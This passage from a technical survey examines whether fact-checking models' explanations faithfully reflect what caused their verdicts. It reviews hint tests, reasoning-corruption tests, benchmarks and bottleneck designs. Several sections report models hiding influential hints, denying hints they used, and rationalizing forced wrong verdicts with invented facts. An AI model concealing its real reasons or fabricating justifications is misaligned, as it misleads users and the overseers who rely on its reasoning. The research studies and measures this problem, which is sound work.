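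### Whether the two outputs share a cause

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked inside the model for a connection between its labels and its explanations. They warned that a large network could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations equally well without using the same information for both. They tested T5-base on commonsense questions and sentence pairs, not on fact-checking.

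One test added random noise to the numerical representations of the input words. If the label changed while the explanation stayed good, or the explanation got worse while the label stayed the same, the two outputs could not be strongly connected. In one example, the question was what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The model produced the label "have fun" and a sensible explanation until the noise reached a certain level, at which point both got worse. The same pattern appeared across the datasets.

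The other test used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the label. The researchers masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words, retrained the model, and measured the quality of its explanations. They then did the reverse, masking the words that mattered most for the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the labels. In both directions, masking the important words reduced performance more than masking random words did.

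T5 passed both tests, which Wiegreffe and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because enough noise will ruin almost any output of a network and, as with CC-SHAP, the same words can matter to the label and the explanation for different reasons. These results from a small, older model are now mainly useful as a warning against assuming that a label and its explanation have the same cause because the same parameters produce them.

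### FaithLens and the reward for useful explanations

*FaithLens* trains an LLM with 8 billion parameters to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain its decision. Its two labels therefore roughly correspond to Supported and a category that combines Refuted and Not Enough Information.

The training begins with examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, which writes reasoning, an explanation and a label. The researchers discard an example if its label is wrong or if the explanation does not make the correct label more likely for the model they are about to train. Another filter keeps the examples varied. Together, the filters reduce the set from 35,554 examples to 11,929.

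FaithLens is then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving one point for a correct label and one for an explanation that leads a weaker model to the correct label. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is not fine-tuned for this task and reads the document and the claim as well as the explanation. The table omits a third point, which is given for correct formatting.

| FaithLens's label | Weaker model's label after reading the explanation | Points |
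|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

There are only two labels, so the models agree when both are wrong. As with the 2020 loss, a wrong label receives a higher reward when its explanation supports the other label than when the explanation supports the wrong one. FaithLens writes its explanation before its label, so the explanation may influence the label, but the reward does not measure whether it does.

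The reward measures how useful an explanation is to a weaker model. It doesn't adjust for leakage, so FaithLens could earn the reward just by stating the correct label persuasively. The weaker model might also have found the answer without help. When the researchers used the much stronger DeepSeek model as the reader instead, the average rating of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suspect that DeepSeek sometimes ignored a bad explanation and answered correctly anyway, so the bad explanation was still rewarded.

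The training worked by the study's own measures. FaithLens averaged an F1 of 86.4 on 12 datasets, slightly above the 86.1 of GPT-5.2, a much larger model. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. Removing the explanation reward cut their average rating to 84.7, but lowered the F1 only to 85.7. Three students also compared explanations on 120 examples, and judged FaithLens's more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

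GPT-4.1 rated explanations only when the label was correct, so the ratings don't cover the cases in which training could reward a contradiction. Replacing the correct label in the explanation reward with FaithLens's own label would penalise those contradictions, but it would still fully reward a convincing rationalization.

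## Interventions on chain-of-thought reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the verdict, so it can influence the verdict but doesn't have to. The verifier draws the verdict y from p(y | x, r), where x is the input and r is the reasoning text. If the claim is that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and the verifier has memorized that date, p(Supported | x, r) might be 0.95 whatever r contains.

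Reasoning can also influence the verdict and still misrepresent what caused it. If an outlet's name leads a verifier to quote only the favourable evidence, that reasoning may determine the verdict without mentioning the name. Researchers therefore use two kinds of test. In one, they add something to the input and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the other, they change the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes.

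### Planted hints

In a hint test, researchers add a cue that favours a particular answer, such as a remark that the user believes the claim is false. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. This works like a counterfactual edit, except that the hint has no bearing on the question.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known hint test in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the hints significantly shifted models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the hints. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought without being asked. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that denied seeing hints they had used.

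More recent results depend heavily on how researchers judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to the same outputs from several families of reasoning models. An LLM judge classified 69.7% of the outputs as faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and another model classified 82.6% as faithful. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, the two classifiers differed by 43 percentage points.

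The study also found that models often acknowledge a hint while thinking but leave it out of the answer. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its thinking text but in none of its answers, and for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures come from keyword matching, so they are approximate. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that answers omitted a hint acknowledged in the thinking at rates of 38.7% to 72.2%, depending on the type of hint. A fact-checking system usually publishes only the justification, so a real influence could appear in the verifier's thinking without reaching readers.

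*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint can still be faithful rather than a rationalization. For example, a hint might prompt a verifier to reread S1, the sentence that gives the bridge's opening date, and the date might then settle the verdict. Reasoning that cited only the date would be incomplete, but it would correctly report the verifier's main reason.

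Hint tests also find only the influences that researchers think to plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search by having an LLM read examples of a task and propose features that might sway the model being tested. The method flags a feature if it makes a statistically significant difference to the model's decisions and the model does not cite it as a reason. Across seven LLMs and three tasks (hiring, loan approval and university admissions), it found unreported influences such as Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing, as well as biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, including gender and race. A similar search could help an auditor discover that a verifier relies on outlet names, even if the auditor had not suspected it.

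### Truncated and corrupted reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether answers depend on the reasoning text by changing the text itself. Their tests would work like this for the bridge claim:

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Expected result if the verdict depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off before the date comparison and ask for the verdict | The verdict often changes |
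| Adding a mistake | Change 1932 to 1934 in one step and let the verifier continue | The verdict often changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace all of it with dots | The verdict often changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the verifier continue | The verdict stays the same |

How much the models' answers depended on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks. The dependence was highest on AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions), and Lanham and colleagues suggest that the models could not do these tasks well without writing out the steps. But answers did not necessarily depend heavily on the written reasoning in tasks where it improved accuracy. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that larger models in the study tended to produce less faithful reasoning. The models tested are now obsolete, and later results do not show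 a consistent effect of size.

The difference between tasks has persisted. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced one reasoning step at a time with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much the log-probability of its original answer fell. For three models before any special training, the average drop on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 0.58 to 1.16, which means that replacing a step typically cut the answer's probability by 44% to 69%. On StrategyQA, where models combine facts to answer yes or no, the average drop was only 0.03 to 0.09, a typical cut of 3% to 9%.

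StrategyQA is closer to fact-checking than GSM8K is, and Mistral-7B did almost as well on it without a chain of thought (72% correct) as with one (77%). On GSM8K, its accuracy was 8% without a chain of thought and 50% with one. Qwen3-8B scored 40% on StrategyQA without a chain of thought and 87% with one. But 40% is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so problems with the format of its answers may explain part of the gap.

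Swaroop and colleagues then trained the models on examples in which replacing a step had disrupted the reasoning. This raised the average drop on StrategyQA to between 0.45 and 0.72. They report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%.

If a verdict stays the same after researchers corrupt a reasoning step, the verifier may not have used the reasoning. Alternatively, it may have detected the error or used the same information from another step. Researchers can distinguish some of these cases by reading what the verifier writes after the change.

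### Consistent stance and causal influence

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built such a check into their definition of faithfulness. They run a reasoning model normally, then run it again with a flawed argument for another answer placed at the start of its thinking and let it continue from there. The benchmark has 7,186 items covering seven tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, GPT-5 screened them, and people reviewed a sample of 70.

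An output must meet two conditions to count as faithful:

- Stance consistency requires the thinking, any explanation and the final answer to favour the same answer in both runs. The model may change its position if it identifies what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.
- Causal influence requires the flawed argument to change the answer favoured by the model's own thinking, its final answer, or both.

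Han and colleagues write the two conditions as χ and κ, each equal to 1 if met and 0 if not. An item is faithful only if χ(o) = χ(o′) = κ(o, o′) = 1, where o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the insertion. They exclude items where the inserted argument favours the answer the model already reached, because no change would be expected.

Suppose a verifier normally answers Supported for the bridge claim, and researchers insert an argument that S1 describes only a trial opening, so the claim is false. There are four likely outcomes:

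| The verifier's continuation | Final verdict | Consistent? | Influenced? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | Refuted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts the argument | Supported | No | Yes | No |
| Argues for Supported without mentioning the flaw | Supported | No | No | No |
| Points out the flaw and argues for Supported | Supported | Yes | No | No |

The last row follows from the formulas, but its result is questionable because the verifier openly explained why it rejected the inserted argument. This caveat also applies to the overall rate: Han and colleagues tested 12 open models and counted 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, often because a model returned to its original answer without acknowledging the change. This shows that the written text did not fully account for the answer, but the model had not written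 the flawed part itself.

One of the seven tasks closely resembles fact-checking, because the model decides whether a table from a scientific paper supports a claim. On average, 57.9% of outputs on this task were faithful, but individual models ranged from 22.6% for gpt-oss-20b to 89.8% for Qwen3-32B. A rate measured on one verifier is therefore a poor guide to another's. Model size did not explain the differences, since across all tasks the larger Qwen3 model was more faithful than the smaller one, while the larger gpt-oss model was less faithful.

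Training had a larger effect. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards a correct final answer in the right format. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Similarly, in the earlier work on citations, training that rewarded correct answers did little to make models use the sources they cited.

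### Expert labels for individual chains of thought

An average rate does not show whether the reasoning behind a particular verdict is faithful, so Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four LLMs. The questions covered logic, maths, biology and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. The experts labelled reasoning unfaithful if it seemed to rationalize a predetermined answer or if its steps did not connect to the question or answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness, and selective explanations were the second most common.

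By the reported counts, experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%). A wrong answer is therefore a warning sign of unfaithful reasoning, but the experts still accepted the reasoning behind many wrong answers as faithful.

Shen and colleagues then tested how well eleven automatic methods identified the individual outputs labeled unfaithful. An LLM that judged the whole chain of thought had an F1 of 62, averaged over the four models and four datasets. The intervention tests did only slightly better than random guessing, which scored 32. Adding mistakes scored 45 and early answering 41.

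The labels are a doubtful standard for that comparison because the experts saw only the text, and, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot tell from an explanation whether it matches the model's internal reasoning. An LLM judge reads the same text and may simply recognise the same visible flaws. Both the experts and the judge could miss a fluent rationalization, while an intervention might detect it and score lower for disagreeing with the experts. Shen and colleagues accept that the labels rest on observable signs and plan to compare them with models' internal processes.

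They also conclude that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect on questions that require specialist or factual knowledge, which would be a problem for fact-checking. Their scores don't clearly support this. Early answering averaged 42 on TruthfulQA and 49 on biology, compared with 42 on logic and 31 on maths. F1 also tends to be higher where unfaithful reasoning is more common, so scores are hard to compare across subjects.

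### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether training a model to do better on one test improves its scores on others. Their method, FaithMATE, has four steps:

1. A model writes several chains of thought for each question.
2. One faithfulness test scores them.
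3. The researchers train the model on the highest-scoring example, and in one version also train it to avoid the lowest-scoring one.
4. They run the other tests on the trained model.

The study used the four corruption tests described above and CC-SHAP, which compares the words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. A sixth test trains the model to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. The study left out hint tests because, as *Lie to Me* had found, their results depend on how one decides whether the model acknowledged the hint.

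The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training on one corruption test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and in 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If improvements and declines were equally likely, about 36 would improve. The tests therefore have something in common, but improving on one does not guarantee improving on another. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because a model trained to respond strongly to changes in its reasoning also responds to harmless rewording.

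Training on the forgetting test improved the other scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The changes were small, however, with the better training method raising scores by an average of 0.020 across all the tests, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Sun reports confidence intervals for two combinations of model and dataset. In each, 43 of 50 intervals excluded zero, but some of those changes were declines. The forgetting test is also slow, taking about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering.

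The forgetting test could be misleading for fact-checking, where the source of the knowledge in a verifier's reasoning matters more than the knowledge itself. Suppose a verifier's reasoning cites S1 for the opening date, and its verdict changes after researchers make it forget that the bridge opened in 1932. The test would count the reasoning as faithful. But S1 was still in the input, so the change suggests that the verifier had relied on its memory and wrongly cited S1.

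### A verdict that settles before its justification

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested how justifications relate to verdicts in fact-checking, using LLaDA-8B. Most LLMs write text in order, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LLaDA starts with a fixed number of blanks and fills in whichever one it predicts with the highest confidence, so it can write the verdict first even when prompted to give the justification first.

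The claims came from the 500-claim development set of AVeriTeC, and the evidence was the questions and answers that annotators chose. LLaDA had to answer either Supported or Refuted. Each output had 64 tokens, about 48 of them for the justification, because longer justifications often stated the verdict outright.

Changing the requested order made little difference:

| Model | Accuracy with the verdict first | Accuracy with the justification first |
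|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |

Qwen3 wrote separate thinking text before its verdict and justification, so it could reason beforehand whichever came first. LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps regardless of the order, and filled in the justification around it.

Devasier then prevented LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had written a set share of the text. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay, 86.6% with a 25% delay, 79.2% at 50%, 73.8% at 75% and 71.9% at 90%. The first quarter of the text was largely formatting, which may be why the 25% delay did not reduce accuracy. LLaDA's leading verdict was often correct early on but became incorrect as the justification grew. Devasier calls this "refinement drift" and attributes it to errors in the justification.

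The drop to 71.9% may be worse than it looks. Accuracies reported for another part of the study imply that about 29% of its claims were supported. If the delay test had the same mix, a verifier that always answered Refuted would have scored about 71%. LLaDA may therefore have drifted towards Refuted in general, although the study does not report how often it gave each verdict. Delaying the verdict also stops LLaDA from filling in its highest-confidence blank first, so part of the decline could come from the unfamiliar order.

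### Forced verdicts and supplied justifications

To test whether LLaDA would rationalize a wrong verdict, Devasier filled one in and had the model write the justification. Another LLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged the results. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, LLaDA rationalized the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or other failures (6%). Because the last category is miscellaneous, the share of clear rationalizations is closer to 50%. Devasier read about 50 justifications to define the categories but does not report how often people agreed with the automated judge.

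One claim was that the American judge Amy Coney Barrett had been confirmed to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence showed that she had been appointed but did not include a date. To justify the verdict Refuted, LLaDA invented a confirmation date of 26 September.

In a final test, Devasier reversed the procedure by giving LLaDA the justifications from the forced-verdict test and letting it fill in only the verdict, after masking words such as "true" and "refuted". Accuracy was 57.3%. With justifications written by AVeriTeC's annotators, accuracy was 97.1%, well above LLaDA's usual score, so the justification can clearly influence the verdict.

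LLaDA followed 85.6% of the justifications that argued for Refuted but only 26.6% of those that argued for Supported. Devasier suggests that masking removed more of the meaning from supporting justifications, while words such as "hoax" remained in refuting ones, and that LLaDA tends to treat claims under examination as false. The gap between 57.3% and 97.1% therefore reflects both the quality of the reasoning and how clearly the remaining words indicate a verdict.

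A verdict that comes first can still depend on the justification in this sense, because the two findings come from different conditions. In a normal run, LLaDA fills in the verdict while most of the justification is blank, so it samples from something close to p(y | x), and later words cannot change the verdict. When Devasier supplies a justification r or delays the verdict, LLaDA samples from p(y | x, r), and r can change the verdict.

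For the bridge claim, the probability of Supported might fall from 0.90 while the justification is blank to 0.30 once it contains the wrong date. The justification could change the verdict, but in a normal run it would appear too late to do so. The 97.1% accuracy with human justifications therefore does not show that LLaDA's own justifications are faithful.

The study covers one model of modest size, which was given good evidence and could not answer Not Enough Information. Devasier attributes the early verdicts partly to how easy this version of the task is and warns that other models may behave differently. An ordinary LLM also cannot write its verdict first when the format requires it to write its reasoning first. Its internal state may still favour a verdict from the start, and early answering can reveal this. If the model gives the same verdict with none of its reasoning as with all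 of it, the reasoning probably did not determine the verdict.

### What carries over to fact-checkers

The hint tests probably transfer best, because fact-checking involves many natural hints, such as the name of the outlet that made a claim or a PolitiFact rating repeated in the search results. Researchers could add a sentence reporting a rating to one retrieved passage, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the thinking and the published justification both mention the rating. Using a published rating may be sensible, unlike following a random hint on a multiple-choice question. But if the rating changed the verdict, a justification that attributes the verdict to the other evidence is unfaithful.

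Writing out its reasoning may not stop a verifier from being swayed by a source's presentation. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how LLMs evaluate sources and ran four, including Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models responded to whether a source described its methods in a professional style but barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. A model that praised the source's methods in its chain of thought might accurately report what swayed it and still give a poor reason to believe the claim.

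Corruption tests are harder to apply. Checking the bridge's opening date takes one comparison, which an LLM can make without writing anything down, so truncating the reasoning would probably not change the verdict. The sentence "S1 gives 1932, which matches the claim" could still correctly describe what the model did internally. For simple claims, a failed corruption test therefore shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, not that the reasoning was false. Changing the date in S1 would better test whether the verifier had used it.

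The written reasoning is more likely to affect the verdict when a claim requires several steps, such as comparing manufacturing jobs under two presidents from the same point in each recovery. If a verifier has to write down intermediate totals to reach the right verdict, changing one of them should affect the result. Testers should therefore report results separately for simple and complex claims, since an average over both would depend mainly on the dataset's mix of the two.

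## Designs that force the verdict to pass through the explanation

Tests on a finished verifier can only reveal that its explanation had no effect on the verdict. Some researchers try to prevent this with a bottleneck, a design in which the system can compute its verdict only from the explanation or the selected evidence. Because this restriction is built into the system, it holds for every claim and doesn't need to be confirmed by experiment. Its value depends on what other information gets through the bottleneck and on how the system chose the explanation.

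### Selecting the evidence first

The best-known bottleneck is select-then-predict. A selector reads the claim and all the evidence and chooses which words or sentences to keep. A separate predictor then receives the claim with only the kept text and returns the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the design in two steps, which for fact-checking become:

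mask = selector(claim, evidence)

verdict = predictor(claim, mask ⊙ evidence)

The mask is a list of ones and zeros, and the symbol ⊙ means keeping only the text marked with a one. For the bridge claim, the mask (1, 0, 0) passes S1, which gives the opening date, to the predictor. It hides S2 and S3, so neither can influence the prediction.

The system has to remove the hidden text before the predictor starts. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, point out that networks such as BERT mix information from the whole input into each word's representation. A high attention weight on "1932" may therefore partly reflect other sentences. Removing those sentences first prevents this mixing.

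### Training a selector

Most datasets give the correct verdict for each claim but do not mark the sentences that justify it, so the selector has to learn from the verdicts alone. This is difficult because ordinary training relies on calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. Each sentence is either selected or not, so a tiny change in the selector usually does not change the selection, and therefore the loss.

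Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced an early version of the design in 2016. Their selector assigns each word a probability of being kept, and training minimises the average loss over masks drawn from those probabilities:

average over masks z of [verdict loss given z + length penalty + fragmentation penalty]

Calculating this average exactly would require trying every mask, and a text of only 20 words has more than a million. They therefore used REINFORCE, a method that draws a few masks at random and makes those with low loss more likely. The length penalty discourages the selector from keeping everything. The fragmentation penalty counts how often the mask switches between keeping and dropping words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

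A few random masks give a noisy estimate of which words matter. When Jain and colleagues trained this design five times on film-review sentences, changing only the random starting point, one version's F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The selector also tended to keep either the whole text or none of it. DeYoung and colleagues had used the same design on FEVER and found no overlap with annotators' rationales.

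Jain and colleagues avoid random masks by training three models separately, in a method they call FRESH:

1. A support model learns to predict labels from the whole text, and an importance method such as attention or gradients scores its words.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection, for example by keeping the top 20% of words.
3. A new classifier learns to predict labels from the selected text alone.

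The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the support model, because that model does not make the final prediction. The guarantee applies to the classifier, which receives only the selection. On long film reviews, FRESH's best F1 was 0.94 with 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for a model that read everything. On reports of medical trials, it was 0.68 with 10% of the text, compared with 0.73. The gap was larger on the film-review sentences, 0.81 compared with 0.90. The study did not include FEVER.

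Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, did test their method on FEVER. It draws on information theory, where an information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that keeps as little information about the input as possible while keeping what is needed to predict the output. Their compressed version is a selection of sentences, and training minimises:

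loss = average of [−log q(y | selected sentences)] + β × Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

Here q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct verdict y, and pⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence j. The target share π is the proportion of sentences the developer wants to keep. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far pⱼ is from π:

KL(p ‖ π) = p × log(p / π) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − π))

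Suppose π is 0.2 and the selector initially keeps each sentence with that probability. Raising the probability for S1 to 0.95 adds a KL penalty of 1.34. If the predictor gives Supported a probability of 0.95 with S1 and 0.50 without it, the change reduces the average verdict loss from 0.56 to 0.08. The total loss falls if β is below about 0.36. Raising the probability for S2 would add the same penalty without helping the predictor, so training discourages it.

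Paranjape and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax instead of REINFORCE. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to each sentence's score and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, so small adjustments to the selector have small effects on the loss. After training, the system keeps the highest-scoring fraction π of the sentences.

On FEVER, with a target of 20%, the system's verdicts had an F1 of 84.7, compared with 89.5 for a model that read the whole document. Forcing the verdict through a small selection therefore lowered F1 by about five points. When the researchers added annotators' rationales for a quarter of the training examples, F1 rose to 88.8, recovering most of the loss.

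### One sentence at a time

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a verifier on FEVER without rationale labels and with almost no loss of accuracy. It classifies the claim once with each sentence of the document and once with no sentence, then uses the most confident prediction instead of learning a separate selector.

For each candidate sentence i, a BERT model produces a score for Supported and a score for Refuted. The higher of the two is its confidence cᵢ, and lᵢ is the usual penalty for giving the correct verdict a low probability. Training minimises a weighted sum of the penalties:

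wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × lᵢ

The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour the most confident candidate. Suppose τ is 1 and the model produces these scores for the bridge claim:

| Candidate | Score for Supported | Score for Refuted | Confidence | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| S3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
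| No sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The weighted loss is 0.12, compared with 0.59 if all four candidates counted equally. Assigning high confidence to candidates that lead to the right verdict lowers the loss, and those candidates usually contain the evidence. Because the weights add up to one, assigning low confidence to every candidate does not avoid the penalties. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary training works.

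The FEVER version in this study has two verdicts and supplies the relevant document. The overlap column shows how well the selected sentences match annotators' rationales. In the last column, a verdict counts only if the verifier also selected a complete annotated rationale. The pipeline is the ERASER benchmark's select-then-predict system, with a selector trained on annotators' rationales.

| Verifier | Verdict F1 | Rationale overlap F1 | Right verdict and rationale |
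|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole document | 90.2 | – | – |
| ERASER pipeline, with rationale labels | 87.7 | 83.5 | 78.1% |
| One sentence, without rationale labels | 90.1 | 75.6 | 72.2% |
| One sentence, with rationale labels | 90.7 | 87.3 | 83.9% |

The labels made the verifier's selections more like those of annotators, raising the overlap from 75.6 to 87.3. This increase isn't evidence of greater faithfulness, because the verdict comes from the selected sentence in both versions. Glockner and colleagues consider selections learned without labels more trustworthy, because they are chosen only for their usefulness in reaching the verdict.

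Their results on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, support this concern. The verifier could select two sentences, and it did so for 51.4% of questions when trained on rationale labels, but hardly ever without them. They then examined cases where the verifier trained with labels chose the same sentence as the verifier trained without them, plus another. When the verifier trained with labels judged an answer true, the shared sentence alone gave the same result in 96.8% of cases, and the additional sentence alone in only 51.3%. The additional sentence had passed through the bottleneck, but the verdict often seems to have depended little on it.

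FEVER suits this design because 98.7% of its training claims need only one sentence. On film reviews, the version without labels had an F1 of 53.3, compared with 90.1 for BERT, because a negative review often praises the acting and a verifier given one sentence cannot weigh it against the rest. The disputed claim about manufacturing jobs under two presidents would cause the same problem, since one sentence might support one side and another sentence the other, and the verdict would follow whichever gave the verifier higher confidence. Glockner and colleagues accept that their guarantee requires ignoring context, and they recommend always showing readers the selected sentence in its original context.

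### Proofs in natural logic

In a second family of designs, the explanation is a procedure that produces the verdict. In *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021), a language model writes a short proof, and a simple program calculates the verdict from only the proof's logical symbols, so the model cannot enter a verdict directly.

The proofs use natural logic, which works on ordinary phrases instead of translating sentences into formulas. Each step replaces a phrase from the claim with a phrase from the evidence and labels the relationship between them with an operator defined in terms of sets. In this table, C is the set of things the claim's phrase describes, E is the set the evidence's phrase describes, and U is everything under discussion.

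| Operator | Definition | Phrase in the claim | Phrase in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | E = C | opened | opened |
| Forward entailment | E ⊂ C | in 1932 | on 19 March 1932 |
| Reverse entailment | E ⊃ C | in 1932 | in the 1930s |
| Negation | E ∩ C = ∅ and E ∪ C = U | opened | did not open |
| Alternation | E ∩ C = ∅ and E ∪ C ≠ U | in 1932 | in 1934 |
| Independence | All other cases | opened | repainted |

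A seventh operator, cover, applies when two sets overlap and together include everything, but ProoFVer does not use it.

The program that reads the operators is a finite-state machine whose states are the three verdicts. It starts at Supported and follows fixed rules for changing state. Equivalence never changes the state. Forward entailment leaves the machine at Supported if it is already there, since more specific evidence still supports the claim. Alternation or negation moves it from Supported to Refuted, and a second negation moves it back. Independence moves it from Supported to Not Enough Information. The verdict is the state after the last operator.

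For the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, the proof from S1 would have three steps:

1. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge" → "The Sydney Harbour Bridge": equivalence
2. "opened" → "opened": equivalence
3. "in 1932" → "on 19 March 1932": forward entailment

The machine stays at Supported throughout. Changing S1 changes the operators and therefore the verdict:

| Evidence | Operators | States after each step |
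|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 19 March 1932 | Equivalence, equivalence, forward entailment | Supported, Supported, Supported |
| The bridge opened on 19 March 1934 | Equivalence, equivalence, alternation | Supported, Supported, Refuted |
| Workers repainted the bridge in 1932 | Equivalence, independence, equivalence | Supported, Not Enough Information, Not Enough Information |

The proof writer is BART, a pretrained language model. As it generates a proof, software restricts its output so that phrases from the claim appear in their original order, phrases from the evidence are copied word for word, and each step ends in a valid operator. This prevents made-up quotations, but a proof can still be wrong about what its source means.

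Even with this structure, ProoFVer was at least as accurate as ordinary verifiers of its time. It labelled 79.47% of FEVER's test claims correctly, compared with 79.16% for a classifier that used the same retrieval method. With an older retrieval method, it scored 79.25%, while the best comparable classifier scored 75.96%. Adding unnecessary sentences to the evidence also changed its definite verdicts less often, in 5.73% of cases compared with 9.36%.

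Krishna and colleagues also asked 15 people, mostly researchers in computing fields, to predict the system's verdicts. The participants saw either a proof, with its operators put into plain English, or the five retrieved sentences. They were right 81.67% of the time with proofs and 69.44% with sentences. Leakage may explain part of this advantage, because a proof step described as a contradiction between the claim and the evidence nearly reveals the verdict.

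Incorrect proofs can be easy to diagnose. One claim said that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, while the evidence called it a comedy drama. The proof shows that ProoFVer labelled both phrases as negations and that the second cancelled the first, which produced the verdict Supported. The ProoFVer paper acknowledges that natural logic also cannot handle ranges of dates or the calculations that many claims require. A later system, *QA-NatVer* (2023), keeps the proofs but chooses each operator by having a model answer questions about the two phrases it relates.

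### Running a generated program

For claims that combine several facts, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, have a language model write a small program, which software then runs. Their system, ProgramFC, gives the program three functions. Question finds an answer, Verify judges a simple claim, and Predict combines the results using AND, OR and NOT. For the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and that its builder was British, the program might be:

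```
fact_1 = Verify("The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932.")
answer_1 = Question("Which firm built the Sydney Harbour Bridge?")
fact_2 = Verify("{answer_1} was a British firm.")
label = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2)
```

The software runs the lines in order. If Question returns "Dorman Long", the third line calls Verify to check whether Dorman Long was a British firm. The label is true only if both facts are true, so the program accurately shows how the system combined its intermediate results.

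Codex, a language model trained on code, wrote the programs after seeing 20 examples, and the language model FLAN-T5 carried out Question and Verify. Comparing this system with FLAN-T5 judging the whole claim by itself shows what the programs add. Every system received the correct evidence. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. HOVER's claims require evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles, and the FEVEROUS claims are limited to those that need only text.

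| Claims | FLAN-T5 alone | ProgramFC, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| HOVER, two articles | 73.69 | 75.65 |
| HOVER, three articles | 65.66 | 68.48 |
| HOVER, four articles | 58.08 | 66.75 |
| FEVEROUS | 90.81 | 92.69 |

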